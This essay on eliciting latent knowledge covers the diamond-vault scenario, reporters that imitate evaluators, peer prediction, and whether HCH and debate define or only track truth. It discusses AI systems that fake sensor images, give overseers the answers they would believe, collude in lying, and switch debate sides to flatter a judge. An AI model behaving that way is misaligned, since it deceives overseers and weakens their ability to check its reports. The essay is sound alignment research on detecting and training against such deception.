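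An owner keeps a diamond in a vault full of locks, traps and sensors too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent images from a camera in the vault and a possible series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system chooses the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

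The owner cares about the diamond, but the ratings depend on the video. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay that retells the case, imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and then steals the diamond. People see a diamond on its pedestal and rate the video highly, so training reinforces whatever actions let the thief succeed. The system might also learn to fake the images itself, even when there is no thief.

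To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that it "knows" (their quotation marks) about the tampering. For this, its calculations only have to contain information that would change the owner's rating if she had it; the predictor needn't understand theft as a person does. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a system to give people this information when they ask for it.

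### Two reporters

Developers could add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly about break-ins too complicated for anyone to follow.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into terms people use. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the description that fits them. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing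 the video and the list of actions. If a photograph covers the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator could be HCH or the judge of a debate, not only a single person. It also distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest answers, which are the most probable according to the system's own model of the world. The direct translator is always honest, but it is truthful only when the predictor is right.

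### 970 against 1,000

Suppose the developers have closed the approximation gap, so that training rewards exactly the answers an ideal evaluator would accept. They ask the reporter 1,000 questions about the vault and give it a point for each accepted answer. The predictor has the right information for all 1,000. The evaluator is right about 970, but in the other 30 cases she mistakes a fake for the diamond.

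| Reporter | Answers the evaluator accepts | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 970 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 | 970 |

Training favours whatever scores higher, so it favours the simulator. The 30 questions make up the truth gap. Even if a better evaluator made only one mistake, the simulator would still lead by one point.

The simulator gains only if it can learn where the evaluator goes wrong. If her 30 mistakes were random, the simulator couldn't tell which questions she would get wrong, so its best guess at her verdict would always be the true answer, and both reporters would score about 970. But Friedl and colleagues prove that when the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns as much reward as possible, however its circumstances change, is an evaluation simulator.

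Developers could instead use only questions that the evaluator is certain to get right. Both reporters would then get full marks, so their scores would give developers no reason to expect the honest one. Friedl and colleagues compare this to training a system to find errors in code. Even if every training label is correct, the system may learn to predict either whether code works or whether an engineer would think it works. These predictions differ only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

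Developers might break the tie in score by favouring simpler reporters. The direct translator might be simpler because it can use work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to model how a person thinks. But if the predictor keeps track of individual atoms, finding the diamond among them may take a very complicated translation, and the simulator might be simpler.

Developers could also connect the reporter to a predictor that works in a completely different way. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to secretly playing a Japanese recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. An honest translator couldn't translate it, but someone who had been making up translations could carry on as before. Christiano and colleagues considered about a dozen proposals and found none entirely satisfactory.

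### Better evaluators

Some of these proposals improve the evaluator. For example, a person could plan the break-ins herself and label the results, since she would know what she had done. Suppose a person could discover 100 software flaws in the camera. The planner thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer who thinks only of three others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer is penalized for a wrong label. But a reporter that checked for all 100 flaws, as a more thorough person might, would get every label right. It would still miss an attack that relied on facts about transistors that no person knows.

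The evaluator could also use debate, or other AI assistants, to learn those facts. Even assuming for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, Christiano and colleagues expect trouble, because training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to learn patterns than doing science that people can follow. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more. If developers can spend only slightly more than the predictor cost, their evaluator would know less than the predictor.

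This objection applies only to evaluators with limited resources. An epistemic theorist could accept it and treat what those evaluators miss as part of the approximation gap.

Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But this model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could use it to predict what the camera will show but not to answer the owner's question. The researchers compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. It might take us tens of thousands of years to discover the code's rules ourselves. But if we had the code and could watch it run, we might find out within a few years which parts correspond to tables and people, and the right match might be obvious once we found it.

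### Inaccessible information

Christiano uses "inaccessible information" to mean information that a model may represent but that people can't reliably extract. He counts information as accessible if people can check it, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. For example, they can check a prediction of what Alice will say tomorrow by waiting to hear her. Information can also be accessible through what he calls transfer, if it comes from the simplest model that provides some other accessible information. A model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly, although Christiano isn't sure it would.

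Nobody can directly check what Alice is thinking. A model trained to predict her words well may represent her thoughts in detail, but that training doesn't teach it to describe them in a way people can understand. If developers reward plausible and consistent descriptions of her thoughts, the model can do well by using the human simulator's strategy, which is to work out which description the person asking would find most believable.

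Christiano doubts that debate or amplification could solve this problem alone. Amplification trains something like the predictor version of HCH, so it can produce only what people would reach by thinking through smaller questions. But some knowledge is like a person's feeling that a tower of cards is about to fall, or that Alice doesn't like them. The person may be unable to give any reason except that such feelings have usually been right. If a predictor has knowledge like this about something nobody can check, Hugh and his copies may never arrive at it, and then a system that imitates them won't report it.

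He knew of no other approach that did better on this problem, and at the time he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy. But he thinks leaving out inaccessible information would have serious drawbacks. He compares doing so to running a company by experiments on easily measured results, which would use up everything the company couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

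### What an evaluator can miss

The simplest way to miss a truth is to lack the evidence. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers weather questions from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can only guess whether an answer about it deserves a reward. In other cases someone eventually gathers the evidence. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but nobody knowingly saw it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Sometimes the evidence is gone for good, as Peirce's critics suppose it is for Caesar's sneezes.

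*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why more thinking doesn't solve this. It argues that information can't correct a language model's answers unless it reaches the model or the records, instruments and reviewers that can affect those answers. The claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead might come from a calibrated instrument, or from a model that has learned what such reports usually look like. The claim is true under the same conditions either way, but only the instrument would have given a different figure if the sample had contained more lead.

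If every sensor in the vault missed the theft, the predictor has no evidence of it either. The direct translator would then report that the diamond was still there, in line with the predictor's model, and a better way of extracting information from the predictor wouldn't help.

People can easily confuse missing evidence with evidence they can't interpret. A comment on John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes this point about the diamond. After the tampering, the sensor readings may be the same as if the diamond were still in place. But the predictor used earlier readings to predict the tampering, and people had access to those readings too but didn't know what signs to look for.

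An evaluator may also reject a true answer because nobody can give her an argument for it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates by camera and laser distance measurements. Its operator sees the same data, but the laser measurements look to her like a meaningless cloud of points. Suppose the system identifies part of the cloud as a cable. If two AI systems debated whether it was one, the system with the right answer might have no argument to offer. This differs from an obfuscated debate, where there is a long argument and the difficulty is finding the mistake in it.

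The evaluator could still trust the system because of its record, as someone might trust an experienced mechanic who can't explain why an engine sounds wrong. This is reasonable if people have checked many of the system's earlier answers. But if they could check only answers about large objects in daylight, the evaluator has to assume that the system is as reliable about thin cables at night.

Sometimes every available evaluator makes the same mistake. Suppose all jewellers test diamonds with a heat probe, and the thief's fake conducts heat just as well as a diamond. A thousand jewellers will accept the fake, just as all of Hugh's copies will accept that 8 × 8 = 66. The shared mistake is also easy to learn, so training will reward a reporter that copies it. An epistemic theorist can answer that ideal jewellers would discover the mistake by comparing the probe with another test. That is plausible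 for heat probes but less plausible for a mistake in how people reason, because they would use the same reasoning to interpret any other test.

Finally, judging a claim can change whether it is true, as with the claim about the uncounted salt. It may be true that vault 12 contains a fake and that nobody will ever have good reason to believe so, but a proper investigation would make this combined claim false by giving someone good reason to believe the vault contains a fake.

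Claims like this one can't be among the evaluator's 30 mistakes, because she judges all 1,000 questions and gets these right. They are a problem only for someone who treats the verdict she *would* give as the truth about claims that nobody ever judges.

### Could we trust a reporter that knew better?

Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, defends the ideal evaluator with an argument that doesn't depend on her being right about everything. He imagines that she can examine the predictor's whole calculation as well as the video. For any question X, the reporter gives the probability that she would assign to X after reasoning perfectly from her own view of the world:

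> answer to X = P(X | the predictor's whole calculation), using the evaluator's probabilities

Demski admits that the proposal is "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. But he argues that no reporter we could have reason to trust would do better. Suppose someone invents a rival reporter. If people could recognize, given enough time to think, that it was more reliable, the evaluator would already have taken the rival's advice into account. Otherwise, they could "never rationally trust" the rival, and by their standards it would just be lucky when it was right and the evaluator was wrong.

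A comment on Demski's post connects this with pragmatism, which the commenter describes roughly as the view that knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. A pragmatist could rule out cases where the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science.

The pragmatist can develop this point using the attack that exploits unknown facts about transistors. We know about that attack only because Christiano and colleagues included it in their story. If no investigation could ever give people in the story a reason to believe the attack had happened, none of them could justifiably say that the predictor knew about it. Developers also couldn't tell whether their training had produced a reporter with this extra knowledge, so it's hard to see how they could aim for one.

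I think this is a good argument against asking developers for a reporter better than Demski's. But it doesn't show that his evaluator would miss nothing, because a reporter can be right even if nobody has reason to trust it. Suppose the rival says the diamond is gone in the 30 cases where the evaluator thinks it is there, and thieves really have taken all 30 diamonds. Tossing a coin would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. The rival gets them right because the thefts affected the sensors, which affected the predictor, so its success is luck only in the sense that people can't explain it.

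Demski could reply that an ideal evaluator with access to the whole calculation would discover this connection. Whether she would depends on what she initially considers possible. Suppose she starts with a one-in-a-million probability that thieves tampered with the camera in this way. She finds several independent signs in the calculation, each ten times as likely if they did as if they didn't. Six signs bring her to roughly even odds, and nine bring her to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of tampering. But if she starts with a probability of zero, no number of signs will change her mind. She also can't assign a probability to such an attack if she has no concept of it.

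Demski recognizes this kind of difficulty. He says a good evaluator would already need probabilities for many other ways the world might work, and would have to know what ordinary claims about diamonds mean in each. That requires solving much of the translation problem in advance. He also grants that his argument isn't much comfort to anyone who doesn't trust human reasoning.

The pragmatist's reply is also about knowledge rather than truth. Even if she is right that nobody, including the predictor, can know what science could never establish, a thief might still have taken a diamond without leaving a trace from a vault where every sensor failed. To deny that there is any truth about whether this happened, she needs a theory of truth such as Peirce's as well as a theory of knowledge.

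Developers also can't train a system on verdicts that science has yet to reach. Reynolds warns against treating all of human science as part of every deployed AI system, because only information that reaches a system can correct its answers. Future physicists may discover the facts about transistors, but today's evaluator will still accept the faked video, and training will still reward a reporter that agrees with her.

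### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction avoids asking anyone to judge whether an answer is right. Economists developed it to get honest answers from groups of people, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give its answer, and then estimates this again after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source's score is:

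> log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source gains the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, the source loses about 0.7 points. Each participant takes a turn as the source for every target.

The method assumes that informed answers are more useful than uninformed ones for predicting what other people will answer. For example, a student who has solved a hard problem can often guess her classmates' mistakes, but a student who got it wrong can't describe the right solution.

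In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, rewarding whichever answer in each pair had the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was much smaller, with only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

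The method did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones even when the expert was less than a hundredth of their size. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judges. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the source, which widens the score gap between helpful and misleading sources.

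Their results for correctness were more mixed. With an expert of half a billion parameters, the correlation between peer prediction scores and whether an answer was right was 0.19, compared with −0.02 for a judge of the same size. With 7 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

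Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if the participants and experts all start with the same expectations about what answers are likely. No participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium would reward any of them more. If these starting expectations differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied enough group. The proofs don't cover participants that lie together. In tests with four participants, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored deceptive answers higher when two or three participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert usually still scored honest answers higher, although its results were inconsistent when three were deceptive.

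Peer prediction could help with knowledge that nobody can put into an argument. Suppose developers train several predictors on different data, and each picks up signs of the theft that people can't interpret. One reporter's answer that the diamond is gone would help the expert predict that the others will answer the same way, and none of them would have to explain why. This works only if enough reporters are honest. If most were human simulators trained on the same people's judgments, they might all agree that the diamond is still on its pedestal.

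A good score wouldn't prove that a reporter was honest. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method can guarantee honesty if its feedback depends only on a system's behaviour, and peer prediction scores depend only on answers. A model might learn to give whatever answer best predicts the others instead of the one it believes, and the difference might appear only after training. Friedl and colleagues' conclusion doesn't cover methods that look for a model's beliefs in its internal workings. Researchers are developing such methods, but the paper doesn't offer one as a solution.

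In the proofs by Qiu and colleagues, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose all the participants have seen only the video of the photograph, and none has noticed any sign of the theft. If they are honest, they will all answer that the diamond is on its pedestal, and under the proofs' assumptions none of them can expect a higher score by answering that it is gone.

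## Whether HCH and debate define truth or only track it

Honest AI systems that have seen only a faked video may all agree that the diamond is still on its pedestal. A realist says they are wrong. Someone who trains systems to match HCH or the winner of a debate will say the same of her own evaluator if such a video fools it, unless she thinks the evaluator's verdict makes an answer true. The table compares the main evaluators that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed.

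| Proposal | Who judges | Evidence | Idealization | When judging stops | One result? | Claim about truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Everyone who investigates | Whatever endless inquiry turns up | Unlimited inquiry | Never | Only if all inquirers converge | Truth is the opinion inquiry would settle on |
| Putnam until about 1990 | A person well placed to judge the claim | What she can find out from there | A good position, sound senses, a clear head | After a proper look | Yes, if the conditions really are good enough | An informal explanation of truth |
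| Superassertibility | Any suitable investigator | Whatever she could gather | Warrant that survives all further information | When nothing more would change the verdict | Only if people can always combine their evidence | Truth may consist in this in some subjects |
| Habermas in 1973 | Everyone who could join the discussion | What the participants bring | Free and equal discussion | When everyone agrees, though anyone may reopen it | Perhaps not | Truth is what everyone would agree on |
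| HCH | One person and his copies | The question and what he already knows | Unlimited perfect copies | At questions a copy answers alone | Not if questions can go round in a loop | None; HCH makes "enlightened judgment" precise |
| Debate | A person who hears two AI systems | Their statements and whatever the judge can check | Perfect play by the debaters | At the turn limit | Only if exactly one answer has a winning strategy | A hypothesis that the winning answer is true |
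| Demski's evaluator | One person | The predictor's whole calculation | Perfect reasoning | When she has considered everything | Depends on her starting probabilities | None; no reporter we could trust would do better |

Peirce and Putnam imagined evaluators with better access to evidence. HCH and debate mainly improve an evaluator's reasoning, so they are closer to Habermas's idealized discussion, whose participants also have only the evidence they bring to it.

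HCH and debate also have to stop at some point, because developers need an answer. In Kovařík and Carey's padlock example, Alice correctly claims that all ten padlocks are locked, but loses because she has only nine turns. A tenth turn would give the judge information that removes the warrant for rejecting her claim, so anyone who explains truth as lasting warrant would say the judge was wrong. Even people who accept an epistemic theory therefore have a reason to deny that a debate of fixed length defines truth.

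### What a defender might mean

Suppose a developer says that her system's answers are true because they are the answers HCH would give. She could mean any of four things:

- Being true consists in HCH accepting an answer, so HCH's verdict defines truth.
- HCH's verdict settles what is true in one subject, such as morality, but not in others.
- HCH's verdict coincides with the truth, whatever it is that makes an answer true.
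- HCH's verdict is the best thing available to reward, though it may sometimes be false.

These claims have different consequences when HCH makes a mistake. If Hugh believes that 8 × 8 = 66, HCH will report that only two numbers below 1,000 have a square ending in 444, although anyone with a calculator can find four. Someone who defines truth by HCH has to say that there are only two, or choose a different Hugh. If she claimed that HCH's verdicts coincide with the truth, this mistake shows that she was wrong. If she claimed that they settle moral questions, a mistake in arithmetic doesn't contradict her. And if she claimed only that nothing better was available to reward, she can start rewarding the calculator's answers instead.

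Christiano claims only that HCH is a good thing to aim for. The case for debate involves a stronger claim, the hypothesis in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the best play leads to true answers. Under this hypothesis, if one of two opposite answers always wins, winning and truth coincide for yes-or-no questions. But the paper also describes how the hypothesis could fail. Debate may help a biased judge who is willing to adjust when the bias is pointed out, but hurt one who enjoys hearing it confirmed. Debate may also improve a judge's verdicts only above some threshold of ability and make them worse below it, and the threshold may be higher for some questions than for others. These failures would be impossible if winning defined truth, because the winning answer would then be true however weak the judge was.

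Mathematicians who study debate sometimes call the winning answer the truth. They use the word as a convenient label, because a proof that debaters can learn which answer wins is valid whether or not that answer is true.

### Plato's question about the gods

If an evaluator's verdicts always matched the truth, we could still ask why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that in Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the action pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. Wright calls this a disagreement about the order of determination.

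An AI debate has examples of both orders. The judge's verdict makes it true that Alice has won, since winning a debate just means getting the verdict. But if she says that the eight numbers add up to 36 and the judge sides with her, they still add up to 30.

Wright developed a test for whether judgments determine the facts in a given subject, and colour is the standard example. We start from the idea that a thing is red if and only if a suitable person would judge, under good conditions, that it is red. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a red chameleon that turns green in good light would be a counterexample, so Wright uses a provisional biconditional instead. The person's judgments determine the facts only if this biconditional meets four requirements:

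1. We can know that it holds by thinking about what "red" means, without having to test it.
2. The good conditions are definite, and don't amount to "whatever it takes to be right".
3. We can establish that the conditions hold without relying on facts of the kind she is judging.
4. Nothing else gives a better explanation of why her judgments match the facts.

For colour, the conditions include outdoor light like that at noon on a cloudy summer's day, a close, fairly still object, and an attentive observer with normal eyesight who understands the colour word. These conditions can be stated without specifying the object's colour. If the object looks red to every such observer under these conditions, it is hard to see what else being red could require.

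Shape fails the test. To judge an object's shape properly, a person has to look at it from several sides, and this helps only if the object keeps the same shape while she walks around it. That is itself a fact about shape, so shape fails the third requirement. It also fails the first, because we need experience to know that things that look square also measure as square.

### A diamond, a theorem and a fair rule

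Whether the diamond is in the vault is much more like a question about shape than one about colour. Suppose the evaluator looks at the stone, tests it with a heat probe and weighs it. These tests support each other only if nobody swaps the stone between them, which is a fact about where the diamond is. She also needs experience to know that no fake would pass all three. When she is right, the best explanation of her verdict starts with the diamond, which reflects light, conducts heat and presses down on the scales. The order of determination therefore runs from the diamond to the verdict, even if this evaluator never makes a mistake, so HCH and debate can track where the diamond is but can't determine it.

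A theorem is a harder case because there is no object to weigh. Suppose a pattern holds for every whole number, but no proof of this exists. A realist would say it is true that the pattern holds, and a philosopher who thinks mathematical truth consists in having a proof would disagree. But neither has any reason to mention Hugh. Even the second philosopher thinks that a competent checker accepts a theorem because its proof is valid, and that the proof would remain valid if every checker rejected it.

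If we tried to repair HCH by requiring that Hugh make no mistakes, the requirement would rely on the kind of facts he is judging, since we can't tell whether he has multiplied 8 by 8 correctly without knowing what 8 × 8 is. An epistemic theory of mathematical truth may be defensible, but it needs a better evaluator than HCH.

Euthyphro's order, in which approval makes something right, is most plausible for questions like whether a policy is fair. In the drought case, Habermas would say that the rule of equal water per person is right because people would accept it in an ideal discussion.

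Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives a reason for allowing truth to depend on judgment in some subjects and not in others. He compares truth with identity, where the word "same" has one meaning but what makes things the same varies. A material object may remain the same object by following a continuous path through space and time, while two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. Similarly, "true" can have one meaning even if what makes claims true varies from subject to subject. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that a joke is funny if human beings could never recognize that it is. Many people feel much the same about a moral truth that no careful and receptive person could ever recognize. Wright adds that they would have to reconsider if moral truth depended on the will of God, or on consequences for society that nobody could calculate.

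But unlike colour, fairness doesn't pass Wright's test. A good judge of the water rule has to be impartial and give everyone's interests the weight they deserve. We can't tell whether she does this without first making judgments about fairness, so fairness doesn't meet the third requirement. Wright concludes that moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape. Moral truth might still consist in warrant that would survive any further moral argument, even if no particular judge's verdict determines it.

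Even someone who accepts Habermas's account has no reason to let HCH decide whether the water rule is fair, because Habermas's evaluator includes everyone the rule affects. Hugh can imagine what a sick villager would say, but his copies know no more about her illness than he does, and none of them will go thirsty. In a debate, one of the AI systems could describe her situation, but the judge would still decide on her behalf how much it matters.

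### Ideal judgment about values

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after correcting their choices through reflection and allowing for differences between groups. This definition leaves open whether moral realism is true. The paper distinguishes actions that people consider good from actions that are objectively good, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether any actions are objectively good. Even if some are, developers have no way to train on them yet.

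The paper sometimes comes close to treating people's judgments as what makes an answer correct. Its example is a game in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to give back. The correct amount may differ between communities. If it is at least half in one community, researchers could find this out by asking previous players how much someone *should* return, but not by asking how much people usually return.

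Ideal-observer theories apply a similar idea to morality as a whole. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed the best-known version in 1952. On his account, whether an action is right depends on how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine any experience, has no personal stake or passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the theory circular.

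A theory like this can explain how a whole village might be wrong about fairness, for example because its water gauge has stuck. But the philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently because they have different temperaments or grew up in different places. A defender can say that fairness is relative to the observer, that there is no truth when observers disagree, or that fully ideal observers would never disagree. Only the last preserves a single correct answer for everyone.

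Reflection may not give even one person definite values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and cites a warning by the economist Robert Sugden that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not reveal settled values, and the values we end up with may depend on which errors we remove first.

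### Whether ideal judges would agree

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on AI alignment assumes, often implicitly, that reasoners under ideal conditions would eventually agree. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom. Replacing Euclid's axiom gives a different but consistent geometry, which may suit a sphere better than a flat surface. Leibo and colleagues think researchers can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence.

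One proposal that Leibo and colleagues criticize is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. He suggested that an AI system should do what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats moral disagreements as mistakes that enough thought would correct. They think many disagreements come from different ways of life and conflicting interests, and they report that some persist however much education, information or time people have. They also worry that imposing one supposedly correct set of values would be coercive.

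They mention four ideas of fairness that would lead to very different rules in the drought. One villager wants equal shares, another wants water to go where the need is greatest, a third thinks those who dug the reservoir deserve more, and a fourth thinks the elders' families should come first, as they always have. All four may know exactly how much water there is.

This is good evidence against simply assuming that people's opinions converge, an assumption Leibo and colleagues set out to challenge. It doesn't show that ideal reasoners would disagree, because nobody has observed people with unlimited time and information. Leibo and colleagues accept that whether opinions converge is something to study.

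Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that communities will come to agree about facts, since communities have different standards of evidence and may rely on experiments, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. But they still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, so it isn't clear how far they would take this view.

If it is correct, it causes more trouble for Peirce than for a realist. If two communities would never agree about whether the diamond is in the vault, because one trusts the camera and the other trusts an oracle, neither answer is true on Peirce's account. A realist can still say that one of them is true. The four villagers are a harder case for her, because nothing about the water seems to favour one idea of fairness over the others.

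Leibo and colleagues suggest relying on institutions that manage conflict, such as courts, legislatures and customs of compromise, instead of agreement on values. These can work even among people who dislike the results. A villager may obey the water council because she considers it legitimate, because obeying suits her or because she fears punishment. These motives help explain how a village stays peaceful, but a stable rule may still be unfair to people too weak to resist it. Anyone who criticizes such a rule needs an idea of fairness that goes beyond what keeps the peace.

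Agreement might not be worth much even if people reached it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record is bad enough that following its preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Developers could instead aim for the result of a fair vote, a moral goal such as benefiting all sentient beings, or whatever values the evidence best supports. The last option leaves the AI system to work out what those values are.

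Dale and Saad are particularly concerned with evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection gave us our beliefs about fairness because they helped our ancestors cooperate, we might have those beliefs whether or not they were true. Hugh's copies and the human judges of a debate all share this evolutionary history, so their agreement wouldn't protect them from this kind of error.

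Dale and Saad argue that facts about evolution can count against a moral belief even if moral truth is just what people would accept after ideal reflection. They are answering the objection that, on this view, evolution can't have misled us because a different evolutionary history would have led to different moral truths, just as a different social history would have led to different table manners. Their example is the belief that wasting food is always wrong. If ideal reflection would lead people to give up this belief once they understood why evolution gave it to them, then facts about evolution would count against it.

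Dale and Saad call debunking arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. But an ideal evaluator of moral questions would have to decide how much weight to give them. Dale and Saad doubt that amplification, the training method based on HCH, would do this well, because such arguments combine difficult questions in ethics, the theory of knowledge and science. There is no agreed way to divide these questions into parts, and copies working on separate parts might reach a distorted conclusion.

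### Debates without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested debate on subjective questions, including moral dilemmas. The researchers first asked four AI models for their opinions on 300 questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The questions had no answer key, so the researchers measured how often each side won rather than how often the judge was right.

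The models were more persuasive when they argued for their original opinion. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge also tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. Agreement between repeated verdicts was 84.5% when both debaters wrote at the same time, 85.9% when they took turns and 77.7% when the judge heard a single adviser. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior opinions had a large influence.

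That could also explain why sincere debaters did better. If all these models learned similar opinions from similar data, a model that defends its own opinion is usually defending the judge's as well. This explanation fits another result, in which a different model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them and rated those *against* the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. So the sincere debaters probably didn't win by writing better arguments.

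A moral realist could say that the judge kept choosing the same side because that side was right. Leibo and colleagues could say that the judge was applying the norms of whoever produced its training data. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own opinions, then let them choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. Switching would be a sensible way to find the right answer if a judge's opinions determined what was fair, but on any other view it is flattery.

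Some of the judge's behaviour looks like a fault on any theory of truth. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in all but one pairing of models. This may be partly because the second speaker could answer the first one's latest argument and had the last word. Whether a policy is fair surely doesn't depend on who speaks last, so developers have a reason to correct this bias whatever they think fairness is.

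### Checks that don't depend on the evaluator

If HCH's verdict defined truth, developers would only need to test how closely their system matched HCH, and they could stop testing once it matched. A calculator would still be useful, since a conflict between its answer and the system's might mean that the system had misjudged what HCH would say. But if developers found that HCH itself gave the conflicting answer, they would have to conclude that the calculator was wrong.

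If HCH only tracks truth, they should keep testing after closing that gap, using checks that don't depend on Hugh's opinions. For the diamond, they could install a second kind of sensor or send someone into the vault.

Checks like these are most useful before developers need to rely on the evaluator. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes looking for ways to identify good judges, ideally methods that don't require knowing the right answers. Developers would still need to know some right answers to test whether a method works, and would then have to hope that judges who do well on those questions also do well on questions where nobody knows the answer. Someone who treats the verdict as the best available thing to reward can accept this risk, but she should expect some failures and keep looking for a better target.

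A developer who thinks that ideal judgment settles moral questions but not factual ones should check the factual and moral parts of an answer separately. In the drought, she would measure the reservoir's depth herself, then ask the villagers which rule they could all accept at that depth. A single score for the whole answer wouldn't show whether a bad rule came from a wrong measurement or from ignoring the sick. The two parts are rarely this easy to separate, though. According to the same paper, human values are so closely tied up with facts that developers can't fully separate them when they train a model.

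### When ideal evaluators disagree

Suppose developers build two versions of HCH, one around a nurse and one around an engineer, and the two versions give different answers. If the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, at least one version is wrong. The developers should find out what information each version has that the other lacks, and then look for evidence that would settle the question. If the disagreement is about a theorem, they should look for the first step in the proof that one version accepts and the other rejects.

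If the two evaluators disagree about whether the water rule is fair, what to do depends on what makes a rule fair. A moral realist will treat this case like the others and suspect that at least one evaluator has made a mistake, although she may not be able to tell which. Someone who defines fairness by ideal judgment can't say that either has missed the truth. She has to choose between them, make fairness relative to the evaluator, or accept that there is no true answer.

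Leibo and colleagues would let different communities shape the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, rather than try to find a winner. They would divide authority among users, companies and regulators. This approach works well for matters such as how blunt an assistant should be, but it is harder to apply to the reservoir, because the villagers share the water and can't each follow their own rule.

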